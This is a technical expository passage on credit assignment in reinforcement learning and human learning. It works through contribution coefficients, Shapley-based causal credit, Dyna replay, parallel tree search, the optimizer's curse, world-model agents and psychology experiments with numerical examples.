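The original method can use the whole later state as the outcome, but Meulemans and colleagues show that this often produces false credit. Suppose an agent takes a key with probability 0.5, then gathers apples, then reaches a locked door with a treasure behind it. The state includes whether the agent has the key, since it needs to know this at the door. If the agent has the key when it gathers apples, the probability that it took the key, given that state, is 1. Dividing this by the original probability of 0.5 gives a ratio of 2, so taking the key gets credit for the apples.

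In episodes where the agent leaves the key behind, that action gets credit for the apples instead. The two errors cancel on average but add noise. In the extreme case, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the ratio is 1/π for the executed action and 0 for all others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the hindsight method is then the same as REINFORCE, the importance-weighted estimate, and so is just as noisy.

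Their remedy is to ask how much the action contributed to the reward instead of to the state. They define a *contribution coefficient* for action a and rewarding outcome u:

w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA) subtracts 1 so that the coefficient is zero for an irrelevant action and negative for one that made the outcome less likely. The agent gathers apples equally often with and without the key, so the key's coefficient for apples is zero. For the treasure, it is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1.

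To calculate the size of the difference, suppose the treasure is worth 10 and the apples are worth 20 or 40 in total, with equal probability. Taking the key is then worth exactly 10. Each method below estimates that value from a single episode, and all are right on average.

| Method | Estimates with the key | Estimates without it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole later state, or REINFORCE | 60 or 100 | −40 or −80 | 73 |
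| REINFORCE minus the average reward of 35 | −10 or 30 | 30 or −10 | 20 |
| Contribution to each reward | 20 | 0 | 10 |

If the apples vary more, and are worth either 0 or 60, the standard deviations become 92, 60 and 10. Subtracting an average removes the predictable part of the apples' value but leaves its variation, while contribution coefficients multiply the whole value by zero. An agent using the coefficients needs 36 times fewer episodes than REINFORCE with a baseline to reach the same accuracy, if it knows the coefficients.

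Meulemans and colleagues also prove that describing the outcome by its reward alone gives the lowest variance in a simplified setting, where only the last step brings a reward and the agent adjusts only its first choice. In this setting, variance falls as the description contains less information about earlier actions, as long as it still determines the reward. Using the whole state never gives higher variance than REINFORCE.

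### Bias and variance in the key-and-door experiments

They tested the method on a track of the same design, with the door 100 steps from the key. The task is small enough for *dynamic programming*, which works through every state to compute exact values and probabilities. They could therefore give each method the true quantities it needed before having it learn them.

The reward-based version of COCOA, given exact coefficients, learned to collect the treasure almost immediately and did as well as a learner with perfect action values. The state-based hindsight method also had exact ratios, but it barely improved on REINFORCE and never learned to pick up the key consistently in the episodes it had. Since its ratios were exact, it failed because it used the whole state as the outcome, not because of poor estimation.

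When neural networks had to learn these quantities, COCOA still needed the least experience across 30 repetitions. The method that used action values learned more slowly because it had to predict the apples as well as the treasure.

An estimate can have low variance and still be wrong, so Meulemans and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared error of the estimate, which counts both bias and variance as error. In the apple example with values of 0 or 60, this ratio is 10²/10² = 1 for contribution coefficients and 10²/60², or about 0.03, for REINFORCE with a baseline. In their experiments, the ratio stayed roughly level for COCOA as the door moved further from the key, but fell for all the other methods. COCOA still did better than the others when its coefficients were considerably biased. A hindsight method that conditions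 on the total reward of the episode did badly because it gives biased gradients even when its probabilities are exact.

The reward alone can also provide too little information. When the experimenters gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, the reward-based version got worse because its network could no longer distinguish the two. A second version, which learns to recognise the rewarding object by its features, kept working. When rewards vary continuously, they can provide too much information. If every state has a slightly different reward, the reward identifies the state, and the false credit returns.

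Learning the coefficients also wastes data. They change whenever the policy changes, so the agent can learn them only from recent behaviour, and the reward-based version learns only from steps that bring a reward.

### Skill and luck

Contribution coefficients average over luck because they compare how often an outcome follows each action. Meulemans and colleagues point out that causal theory allows a stricter comparison, which infers the luck in the run that took place and works out what another action would have earned with the same luck. For the traveller, the comparison would then use what the hill would have earned that day instead of what it usually earns.

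Li and colleagues built an example to separate actions that cause a reward from actions that only precede it. An agent's first action sends it down one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action decides the reward, with one choice earning 1 and the other 0. On the luck branch, it gets 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever its last action is.

An agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average in either branch. The first action therefore has an advantage of zero, and its hindsight ratio for a reward of 1 is 1. Yet in a run where the agent then made the right last choice, it would have earned 0.5 less on average if it had gone to the luck branch instead.

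To capture this, Li and colleagues take one observed run, redraw some of its actions from a baseline policy (here, the agent's own random policy) and simulate what follows. The table shows the results for a win on the skill branch. It uses a shortened version with only two actions, where chance settles the lucky reward as soon as the agent enters the branch with that reward.

| Redrawn actions | Average reward | Loss |
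|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| First | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings, can divide the loss among the actions. Each action's credit is the loss that redrawing it adds, averaged over every order in which the actions can be redrawn one at a time. The first action adds 0.25 when redrawn first and nothing when redrawn second, so its credit is 0.125. The last action adds 0.5 when redrawn first and 0.25 when redrawn second, so its credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.5, the amount by which this run beat the average.

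On the luck branch, the last action gets zero credit. The first action gets 0.25 when the agent is lucky and −0.25 when it is unlucky, which averages to zero. In Li and colleagues' comparison, only their method gave the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. They also report that only their method and the advantage gave the last action on the luck branch zero credit. But an exact contribution coefficient would also be zero there, because that action does not change the odds.

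The first action gets extra credit only in winning runs. When the agent makes the wrong last choice on the skill branch, the credits are −0.125 and −0.375, so the first action's credit averages zero over all its skill runs, just like its advantage. This is expected because Li and colleagues prove that their credits produce the same average policy gradient as the original rewards. The method doesn't change the average direction of learning, so any gain in speed has to come from less noise or better use of each run.

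### A definition of causal credit

Li and colleagues define causal credit by four conditions. The first two give an action zero credit if it did not cause the outcome and nonzero credit if it did. If two actions have equal effects, the one whose alternatives were more probable gets more credit, so an action that the agent would have taken anyway gets little. If two actions have the same alternatives, the one with the larger effect gets more credit.

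They state as a theorem that their values meet all four, but the second can fail. Suppose the luck branch instead pays off three times in four, and the agent again wins on the skill branch. Redrawing only the first action now gives an average reward of 0.875, a loss of 0.125. Redrawing only the last gives a loss of 0.5, and redrawing both gives a loss of 0.375. The first action adds 0.125 in one order and −0.125 in the other, so its credit is zero, even though it decided which branch the agent entered. Choosing the skill branch helps if the agent then makes the right last choice, but hurts by the same amount if it then chooses at random. The published proof shows that a cause makes a difference in one case, but doesn't account for another case cancelling it.

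Their method also needs a rule for which random outcomes to keep fixed when it simulates a different action. In one of their examples, an agent receives 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if it takes a certain action. The coin gives the rewards a standard deviation of 50, which makes the action's effect of 1 hard to detect. If the simulation keeps the same coin toss and changes only the action, the difference in reward is exactly 1 every time. If it tosses the coin again, the difference has a standard deviation of about 71.

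The general procedure, however, reuses an observed result only where the simulated state and action both match the observed ones, and draws a new result everywhere else. Applied strictly to this example, it would toss the coin again if the action changed. Li and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that the chance events behind different states and actions are independent, and they note that any such decision problem can be described this way without changing its best policy. Keeping the best policy the same does not establish what would have happened under a different action. The river would have been just as high that morning if the traveller had taken the other path, so drawing a new water level for that path does not show what would have happened to her there. She could avoid this by including the water level in the state at the fork.

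The credit also depends on the baseline. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent needs 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the baseline is random behaviour, all the steps before the door opens get nearly the same credit, because a mistake at any of them would probably have ruined the run. If the baseline is a policy that already knows how to walk to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door opens get almost no credit. Picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that this policy would have missed share the credit equally. Both results are valid because they compare the agent with different alternatives.

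### Does causal credit speed up learning?

Li and colleagues combined their credits with PPO and compared the result with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit methods, including COCOA. On a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck task without added noise, several of the older methods did as well or better. When Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the new method beat all of them.

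The largest reported gap between the methods comes from a task where only the first of 100 actions matters. That action determines whether the final reward averages 1 or 0, and every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the new method always found the right action, while REINFORCE found it in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to noise that cancels when the real and simulated runs share it. But under their rule as written, changing the first action would produce new noise from then on, so the size of the gain may depend on how the simulator handles its random numbers.

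In a third task, the agent has to make up to 25 correct moves in a row. At each step it can take a shortcut that ends the episode with about half the final reward. Every run began with one successful example in memory, so the task tested whether a method could learn from a known success. All the earlier methods failed by the time the sequence reached 15 moves. The new method handled longer sequences, but only when combined with a scheme that replays the runs in which actions had the most causal effect. It too got worse on the longest sequences, because a random change to any move usually ruins the whole sequence and leaves nothing to compare.

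Simulating one run for each real one doubles the number of steps per episode, but in the first two tasks the method needed so many fewer episodes that it still took fewer steps in total. The chain task used 16 simulated runs per episode, or 17 times the steps, and the method needed fewer episodes but more simulation in total.

### Why the test tasks are small

Researchers can seldom check credit in a real problem because nobody knows the correct credit. In these experiments they could compute it, which let Meulemans and colleagues trace the state-based method's failure to its definition rather than its training. The need to compute the correct credit also keeps the tasks small. DoorKey has 400 states, and its 13 steps allow 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to choose which actions to redraw. With 100 steps there are about 10³⁰ ways, so even a fast simulator can only sample them.

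The tasks also contain apples unrelated to the key and long stretches of actions that have no effect, which are the difficulties the new methods address. Li and colleagues expect little advantage where most actions matter, chance plays no part, or rewards come immediately. They leave tests on Atari games and MuJoCo, a standard simulator for robot movement, to future work. Success on a 100-step track therefore shows that a definition of credit can work, but gives little indication of how much it would help an agent that sees camera images and earns many different rewards.

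Their method needs a simulator that can return to any point in the walk and continue from there with a different action, which no traveller can do. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a learned world model could supply such simulated runs for their own coefficients. A world model would not have to change with the policy, and it could learn from steps without rewards. But the agent would then be judging its actions by a model that may have caused the bad decision.

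## Learning from simulated experience and its errors

An agent with a world model can learn from simulated steps as if they had really happened, or it can simulate ahead from its current state and use the results to choose its next action. In both cases, it assigns credit inside the simulation before it finds out whether the simulation was right.

### One reward in a corridor

In 1990 Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, a design that learns from simulated steps. As Sutton explains in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a single learning rule works on both real and simulated experience. The version called Dyna-Q repeats four steps:

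1. Act. The agent takes action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Update the value. The agent applies the Q-learning rule, Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.
3. Update the model. The agent stores r and s′ as its prediction for taking a in s.
4. Replay. The agent picks a state and an action that it has tried there before, looks up the stored r and s′, and applies the rule from step 2 to them. It does this n times and then acts again.

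Suppose a corridor has four cells, A to D, and stepping forward from D reaches the exit and earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and every value starts at 0. After the agent's first walk, the values of A, B and C are still 0, because each of those steps earned no reward and led to a cell whose value was still 0. The last step raises D's value to 1. Without replay, credit would move back only one cell per walk, as in the bucket brigade, but with replay the agent can improve the values of C, B and A while standing at the exit.

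| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After replaying the step from C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After replaying the step from B | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After replaying the step from A | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The order matters, since replaying A first would change nothing. If the agent draws at random from its four remembered steps, it needs an average of four draws to get C, four more to get B, and four more to get A, or twelve in total. An agent that replayed the walk backwards would need three. The hippocampus of a resting rat sometimes replays a recent path in reverse.

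Replay also updates the values of places the agent did not pass on the way to the reward. Suppose that on an earlier visit the agent entered an alcove beside B, returned to B, and left the way it came. Its model still contains the step from the alcove to B. Once B is worth 0.81, replaying that step makes the alcove worth 0.73. An eligibility trace could not update the alcove's value, because it covers only the states on the walk that led to the reward.

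*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, tests the effect of replay in a maze of 47 cells. Without replay, the agent needed about 25 trips to come close to the best route. With 5 replayed steps for each real step, it needed about five trips, and with 50 it needed three.

### How replay can exaggerate one bad day

Dyna-Q uses a simple model that treats the world as deterministic, so it predicts that an action in a given state will have the same result as last time. This works in a maze, where each move always has the same result, but not on a river, where shifting currents can change the result.

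The traveller values the river path at 6.8 when she meets the flood and gets 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the real walk lowers the value to 6.32. Her model now predicts 2 for the river path, so each replay moves the value closer to 2. After four replays the hill has the higher value, and after fifty the river path's value is 2.02, although all 51 updates come from a single observed flood.

A model that records how often each result occurred avoids this. If her ten earlier walks included six dry ones, the eleven walks average 70/11, or about 6.4, and replaying them at random keeps the value near that average. Replay makes the values agree with the model, so it helps only to the extent that the model is accurate.

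Models also become wrong when the world changes. Sutton let his agents learn a short route through a maze, then blocked it and opened a longer one. The Dyna-Q agents kept walking into the barrier, corrected their models, and found the other route after about 800 steps. In a second test, he opened a shortcut and left the old route intact. The ordinary agents never found the shortcut, because their models didn't include it and the old route still worked. According to the textbook chapter, more planning made them less likely to discover it.

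A plan based on an overly optimistic prediction leads the agent to where the prediction fails, but an overly pessimistic prediction keeps the agent away, just as a spurious proof kept the agent from taking the 10-dollar bill.

Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus of ε√n to the reward of an action, where n is the number of steps since the agent last took it in the real environment. An action untried for 3,000 steps gets ten times the bonus of one untried for 30. Replay passes the bonus back through the maze like any other reward, so the agent may cross several cells to retry an action it hasn't taken recently. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. It earned slightly less reward before the shortcut opened because many of its tests found no change.

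### From a simulated leaf to the first move

Tree search uses simulation to choose the next action. The tree starts from the present state, each branch is a possible move, and each *leaf* is a state where the tree currently stops. *Watch the Unobserved* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual form, Monte Carlo tree search, as a loop of four steps. The program follows promising moves down to a leaf, adds a new state there, estimates its value by simulating onwards, and passes the result back up the path. The paper calls the last step backpropagation, although it involves no neural network gradients.

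Going back up from the leaf, the program multiplies the estimate by γ at each move and adds that move's reward. Suppose the leaf's value is estimated at 8, the first move has a reward of 0, the second move, which leads to the leaf, has a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The second move gets 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the first gets 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.38. Each move's score is the average over all the simulations that went through it. If the first move had an average of 5 from three simulations, its new average is (15 + 7.38)/4, or about 5.6.

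A first move can thus get a poor score because a poor second move followed it. The search reduces this error by returning more often to the better continuations, which then make up most of the average. To balance known quality against uncertainty, it picks the move with the highest

V + β √(2 ln N / n)

where V is the move's average score, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has visited the state before the move, and β sets how much uncertainty counts. A move with few simulations gets a large second term.

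The program can return to the same decision point hundreds of times, which solves much of the credit assignment problem within the simulation. But basic tree search learns nothing lasting from what happens after it executes a move. If the move turns out badly, the program searches again from the new state with the same model, and it would make the same mistake if it faced the earlier decision again.

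### When many workers search at once

A program can save time by splitting the simulations among several processors, or workers. Each worker then has to choose a path before the others have returned their results. If they all apply the formula to the same scores, they all simulate the same path.

Suppose the traveller's planner scores rewards between 0 and 1. It has simulated the river and the hill ten times each, with average rewards of 0.60 for the river and 0.55 for the hill. With β = 1, the river gets 1.37 and the hill 1.32, so sixteen workers starting together would all simulate the river.

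One correction is a *virtual loss*. When a worker starts down a path, the program lowers the score of every move on it until the result arrives. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) traces the method to a 2008 paper but cannot establish who invented it.

Liu and colleagues instead count the pending simulations. Their formula adds this number to both visit counts, N and n, so a move looks less uncertain while many workers are still simulating it. In the example, the first two workers take the river and the third takes the hill.

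The two corrections differ more after many simulations. Once each path has been simulated 1,000 times, fifteen pending simulations barely change the uncertainty, so counting them sends all sixteen workers down the river path, which by then is clearly better. A virtual loss of 0.1 per worker still outweighs the 0.05 difference between the averages, so it would send half the workers to the hill.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 15 Atari games with sixteen workers and 128 simulations per move. It had the best average score of the parallel methods in 12 games and was significantly better than virtual loss in 7. In *Road Runner* it scored 46,720, compared with 24,680 for virtual loss. A search that ran one simulation at a time scored 52,300 but took about sixteen times as long.

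When a tree search runs simulations in parallel, counting the pending ones corrects the visit counts but doesn't supply the missing results. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove that a parallel search can fall permanently behind a sequential one unless it meets two conditions. Its visit counts must include pending simulations, and its average scores must match, on average, those a sequential search would have after the same number of simulations. None of the existing methods they examined met the second condition.

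For trees two moves deep, counting pending simulations provably adds regret of order M/√(ln n), where M is the number of workers and n is the number of simulations. This added regret shrinks to zero very slowly. Going from a thousand simulations to a million reduces it by only 29%.

### The best-looking branch is usually overrated

Suppose an agent simulates K plans that are all equally good. Each simulation gives the plan's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased. But the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that plan is likely to be one whose error was large and positive. On average, its estimate exceeds its true value by the following amounts:

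| Number of plans, K | Average excess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

An agent that picks the best of 100 plans should therefore expect a prediction error of about −2.5 when it acts. Neither the action nor the world causes this error. Every other plan would have earned the same, and the error would have been closer to zero if the agent had simulated fewer plans.

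James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It persists when some plans really are better than others, even if the agent nearly always picks the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaced some of their figures because of an error in the simulation. When the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent chooses correctly 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published. At two standard deviations, it chooses correctly 92% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.21.

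*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, distinguishes disappointment from regret. Disappointment depends on how far the estimate for the chosen option exceeds its true value, while regret depends only on which option the agent chose. With ten equally good plans, the average disappointment is 1.54 and the regret is 0.

An agent that corrects only its estimate for the plan it executed can be misled for a long time. Suppose it has 100 plans that are all worth 0, keeps its first estimate of each plan until it executes it, and learns a plan's exact value by executing it once. It executes the plan with the highest estimate, gets less than it expected, and moves to the next highest. About half the estimates are too high, so it will execute about 50 plans before this stops happening. After each failure it could blame that particular plan, when the only fault was in how it selected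 plans.

### Expecting less, or simulating twice

The remedy in the 2006 paper is to adjust each estimate with Bayes' rule before comparing them. If true values vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and the estimate's error has variance σ², the adjusted value is

μ + (estimate − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

When σ is large compared with τ, the agent moves its estimate most of the way back to the mean. If all estimates are equally noisy, the order of the plans stays the same and only the expectation falls. If some estimates are noisier than others, the choice can change too. Suppose plans are typically worth 5, with τ = 2. A familiar route has an estimate of 8 with σ = 1, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 10 with σ = 3. The adjusted values are 7.4 and about 6.5, so the agent should take the familiar route.

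The method requires the agent to know how plans usually turn out and how noisy its simulations are. The agent needs less knowledge if it picks the highest-scoring plan with one set of simulations and estimates that plan's value with a fresh set. The errors in the fresh set did not influence the choice, so they average zero for the chosen plan.

Q-learning needs a similar correction because each update takes the highest estimate and passes it back to earlier states. If every state has ten equally good actions and each estimate has a new error of standard deviation 1, the value of the last state is too high by 1.54. With γ = 0.9, the state before it is too high by 1.54 + 0.9 × 1.54 = 2.93, and the excess approaches 15.4 in states far from the end. Replay spreads this excess through the model as efficiently as it spreads a real reward.

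Hado van Hasselt's *double Q-learning* (2010) keeps two tables of values, Q₁ and Q₂. After each step the agent tosses a coin to decide which one to update. When it updates Q₁, it uses Q₁ to pick the next action but Q₂ to value it:

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α[r + γ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)], where a* is the best action in s′ according to Q₁

The two tables are updated from different steps, so if lucky outcomes raised an action's value in one table, they usually did not raise it in the other.

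Double estimation, which chooses an action using one table of estimates and takes its value from a second, can make estimates too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each table's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate in one table averages 1.20, which is too high. The first table picks the better action 76% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76. That is too low as an estimate of the best action's value, but it equals the average reward of an agent that chooses actions using the first table.

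### How planners exploit a faulty model

The errors so far were random, and an agent can reduce them by simulating more. If it averages 100 runs of each of ten plans, the errors' standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 and the expected disappointment falls from 1.54 to about 0.15. More simulation does not reduce errors in the world model, because every run repeats them.

Suppose the traveller's map shows a footbridge that no longer exists. She compares 100 routes, three of which cross the bridge. Her model values those three at 15 when they are really worth 2. It values the other 97 correctly, and none of them is worth more than 10. The model's average error over all the routes is only 0.39, but she will choose a route that crosses the bridge, where the error is 13, because the search correctly picks the highest estimated value. Examining more routes makes the search more likely to find other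 errors of this kind.

Model errors also build up over the course of a simulated run. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a run of 5 steps is free of errors 90% of the time, but a run of 50 steps only 36% of the time. Michael Janner and colleagues limited this buildup in 2019 with MBPO, which starts short simulated runs from states the agent has visited. The agent can still learn about distant rewards because it estimates a value for the state where each run stops, but it then depends more on that estimate and less on the model.

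Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same experience. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and often differ where data are scarce. If the planner averages their predictions, an error that only one model makes has less effect on a plan's predicted value. If five models have independent errors of standard deviation 1, averaging them reduces the expected disappointment from choosing among ten equally good plans from 1.54 to 0.69. The planner can also subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Neither measure helps if all five models learned from the same old map, because they will make the same error about the bridge. An ensemble usually gives its members equal weight, unlike MOSAIC, which weights each model by its responsibility.

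### Training the model on what matters for value

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) converts what it observes into an internal state, from which it learns to predict the reward, the value, and the moves that its tree search will favour. It doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. Earlier world models were often trained to predict the next image, so they also modelled details that made no difference to any decision.

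To train, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs its model forward from the first position, using the moves it actually made. It compares its predictions with the real rewards, with a value based on what happened later, and with the moves its search preferred at each position. It then uses the sum of the errors to update all parts of the network together, including the part that advances the internal state. Training therefore corrects the model only to the extent that the model affected those predictions.

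The traveller's model could leave out the colour of the river, but it would have to predict whether she can cross it. However, nothing ensures that its predictions are right for routes she has never taken. MuZero's search can still consider sequences of actions that MuZero has never played, and an error in the model's predictions for one of them remains until MuZero plays it.

The third version of Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, was published in *Nature* in 2025. Its world model learns to reconstruct what the agent sees, along with rewards and the end of an episode. The agent then practises inside the model by simulating about 15 steps from remembered states and training an actor and a critic on the results. With the same settings throughout, it learned more than 150 tasks. It also collected diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples, a task that requires a long chain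 of intermediate tools and materials.

Dreamer trains its world model on real experience, but it trains its actor on simulated runs. A real failure makes the actor less likely to repeat an action only after the failure has changed the model and the changed model has produced worse simulated results for that action. One real failure can therefore affect behaviour in many related situations, but a failure the model cannot represent may not change behaviour at all.

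Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues released later in 2025, learned from recorded Minecraft play and practised only inside its model. It then obtained diamonds in the real game. An agent trained this way cannot discover its model's mistakes during practice, because it does not try its own plans in the real game until training is over.

### Comparing imagined worlds before each action

*ParallelWorld* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) uses imagined outcomes only to choose actions. The system controls agents that move cameras and handle objects. A planner proposes several actions, and a simulator or an image model predicts the result of each. A verifier compares these results with the task and drops the unpromising ones. The planner can then extend the remaining branches or stop. When it stops, the agent executes only the first action of the best branch, observes what happens, and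 starts again.

The first test was ESI-Bench, where an agent explores a virtual scene to answer questions about it. In 26 of 28 categories, ParallelWorld was more accurate than an agent that explored one action at a time. Accuracy rose from 71% to 90% on changes the agent had not witnessed and from 58% to 78% on partly hidden objects. It fell from 60% to 50% on whether one rigid object fits in another.

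In this test, however, the branches came from the benchmark's own simulator. The system copied the scene, tried an action in the copy, and saw the true result. Chen and colleagues explain that a learned model would have had to guess the information the agent was looking for. The gains therefore show how much it helps to see the real results of several actions before choosing one, which no agent outside a simulator can do.

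The second test is closer to the traveller's position. In LIBERO-Pro, a simulated robot arm follows instructions after the experimenters have changed the instruction or swapped the objects' positions. A general image generator, GPT-image-2.5, drew a picture of what each action would achieve. Over 800 trials, ParallelWorld succeeded in 70.5% on average, compared with 61.1% for HarnessVLA, the system it was built on. The largest gain in any setting was from 56% to 83%, but in the longest tasks with swapped objects, success rose only from 29% to 30%.

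Chen and colleagues also varied the number of actions the planner compared, using three of the harder tasks and 30 trials for each method.

| Method | Success | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| No imagination | 23% | 417 s |
| Always 2 actions | 10% | 2,930 s |
| Always 4 actions | 37% | 4,890 s |
| Planner decides how many | 73% | 2,402 s |

They conclude that a planner made to compare a fixed number of actions compares too few when the choice is hard and too many when it is easy. The advantage of letting the planner decide how many to compare is large even for 30 trials, but the apparent harm from comparing two actions was a difference of only four trials and could be chance. Even the best version took almost six times as long as acting directly.

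Some failures resembled the missing footbridge. The image generator drew a convincing picture of success, but the robot failed because the picture left out how the gripper and the object would behave on contact. A verifier that picks the most promising picture will tend to favour overly optimistic ones, though Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

Executing one action at a time limits the effect of a misleading generated image, because the next search starts from a real observation. But Chen and colleagues don't describe any step that uses the mismatch between the image and the observation to change the image generator, the verifier or the planner. The system could therefore generate the same misleading image again in a similar situation.

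*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) proposes a conceptual design for an agent that would use such mismatches. After acting, the agent would revise its account of what causes what, its estimate of how much is left to chance, and its policy. The model separates chance events in the world from errors in the agent's senses, so the agent need not treat a misread signpost as evidence about the river. The revisions are driven partly by "failure attribution", which is another name for the credit assignment problem.

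Dyna, MuZero and Dreamer skip that step and fit their models to whatever happened. If the traveller misses a turning and ends up in the reeds, a model that records only "took the river path" will learn that the river path sometimes leads to the reeds. That forecast is correct for someone who walks as carelessly as she did. But she can't learn from simulation that watching the turnings would help unless her model includes how carefully she walks.

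## Experiments on how people assign credit

Psychologists can't observe credit assignment directly, so they infer it from what people choose next. Someone who becomes much less likely to repeat a choice after a bad outcome has probably blamed the choice, while someone whose behavior barely changes may have blamed something else. To tell these cases apart, experimenters build small games in which they control the true cause of every outcome, then change what the players see or believe about that cause. Most of their analyses estimate a learning rate, the fraction of a prediction error by which a person changes her estimate.

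### Blaming a thief instead of the mine

In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine mining for gold. On each turn they chose one of two mines and received gold or worthless rocks. A hidden character sometimes interfered. In one territory the character was hostile and caused only bad outcomes, in another it was generous and caused only good ones, and in a third it interfered at random.

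Suppose a mine yields gold 70% of the time when left alone, and a thief replaces whatever comes out with rocks on 30% of turns. Rocks then appear with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the probability that the thief caused them is 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. Rocks should therefore change a player's estimate of the mine only about 41% as much as they would without a thief. Gold can only have come from the mine, so it should count in full. The thief's probability is calculated in the same way as a responsibility, with the thief as one of the models.

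In two experiments, with 80 and 255 people, players tended to learn more from good outcomes when a hidden character in the game was hostile, and more from bad outcomes when it was generous. In this game, a person's beliefs about hidden causes could reverse the imbalance, which psychologists often describe as a fixed feature of a person, such as optimism.

In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) gave a version of the game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. The characters were now a robber, a millionaire and a sheriff, and after each outcome the players said whether they thought the character had caused it. Players of all ages gave sensible answers, attributing rocks to the robber and gold to the millionaire, although younger players more often said that the character had caused the outcome.

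The age groups differed more in their choices than in their answers. Cohen and colleagues compared seven models of learning in three age groups and estimated the probability that each model best described more people in a group than any other model did. For children under 13, the model with the highest probability (0.98) was the simplest, which has one learning rate and ignores the hidden character. A child who learns this way finds the better mine in the robber's territory, then lowers their estimate of its value every time the robber strikes. For teenagers and adults, the models with the highest probability (0.89 and 0.75, respectively) discount outcomes that the character probably caused.

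The adult result agrees with the original study but is the least certain of the three. The children's result is more surprising because the children could name the cause but still failed to use it. A correct world model does not help an agent assign credit if the agent never uses that model when learning values.

Neither study tested how people discover a hidden cause, because the experimenters told everyone what the characters did. Asking for the cause on every turn may also have prompted the older players to use it. The model comparison included only seven models, so an untested model might fit better.

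### When the hand misses the target

McDougle, Boggess and colleagues (2016), in *Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning*, tested whether people separate bad choices from bad movements. A diner who knocks over her coffee should blame her hand, and her opinion of coffee shouldn't change. In the experiment, players chose repeatedly between two targets. At any moment, one target was safe, with frequent small rewards, and the other was risky, with rare large ones. For example, one might give 10 points with probability 0.9 and the other 90 points with probability 0.1. Both average 9 points, so neither choice is better, and any lasting preference shows how the player learns.

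Sixty people played in three groups of 20. One group pressed keys, and the experimenters told them they had no control over misses. The other two groups reached for the target by moving a robotic handle while a mirror hid their hand, and the experimenters told them they would score only if they hit it. One of these groups saw a cursor that showed where each reach had landed, while the other saw only whether the reach had hit. A computer had fixed all the hits and misses in advance, and it shifted the cursor slightly when a reach did not match the planned outcome.

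People who pressed keys preferred the safe target, those who saw the cursor preferred the risky one, and those who reached without a cursor showed no clear preference.

To explain this, McDougle and colleagues fitted a model with one learning rate after hits, α_hit, and another after misses, α_miss. If a target pays r with probability p, its estimated value settles around

V = p α_hit r / (p α_hit + (1 − p) α_miss)

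The two targets in the example then look like this:

| How much a miss counts | Safe target | Risky target |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much as a hit | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| As much as a hit | 9 | 9 |
| A tenth as much as a hit | 9.9 | 47 |

Choosing the risky target results in a miss nine times in ten, so its estimated value depends heavily on how much the player lowers that estimate after each miss. The fitted learning rate for misses, α_miss, was high for people who chose by pressing a key and low for those who saw their cursor land off the target. The second group seem to have attributed most of their misses to their arm movements rather than to the target.

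McDougle and colleagues thought that an automatic signal did this. The brain predicts where the hand will land, and if the cursor appears somewhere else, the mismatch is a *sensory prediction error*, which the brain also uses to correct the next reach. In a second experiment, with 40 people, they varied the instructions so that some key-pressers believed they could control the misses and some reachers believed they could not. The instructions had no detectable effect on the choices, with key-pressers still playing safe and reachers still taking risks.

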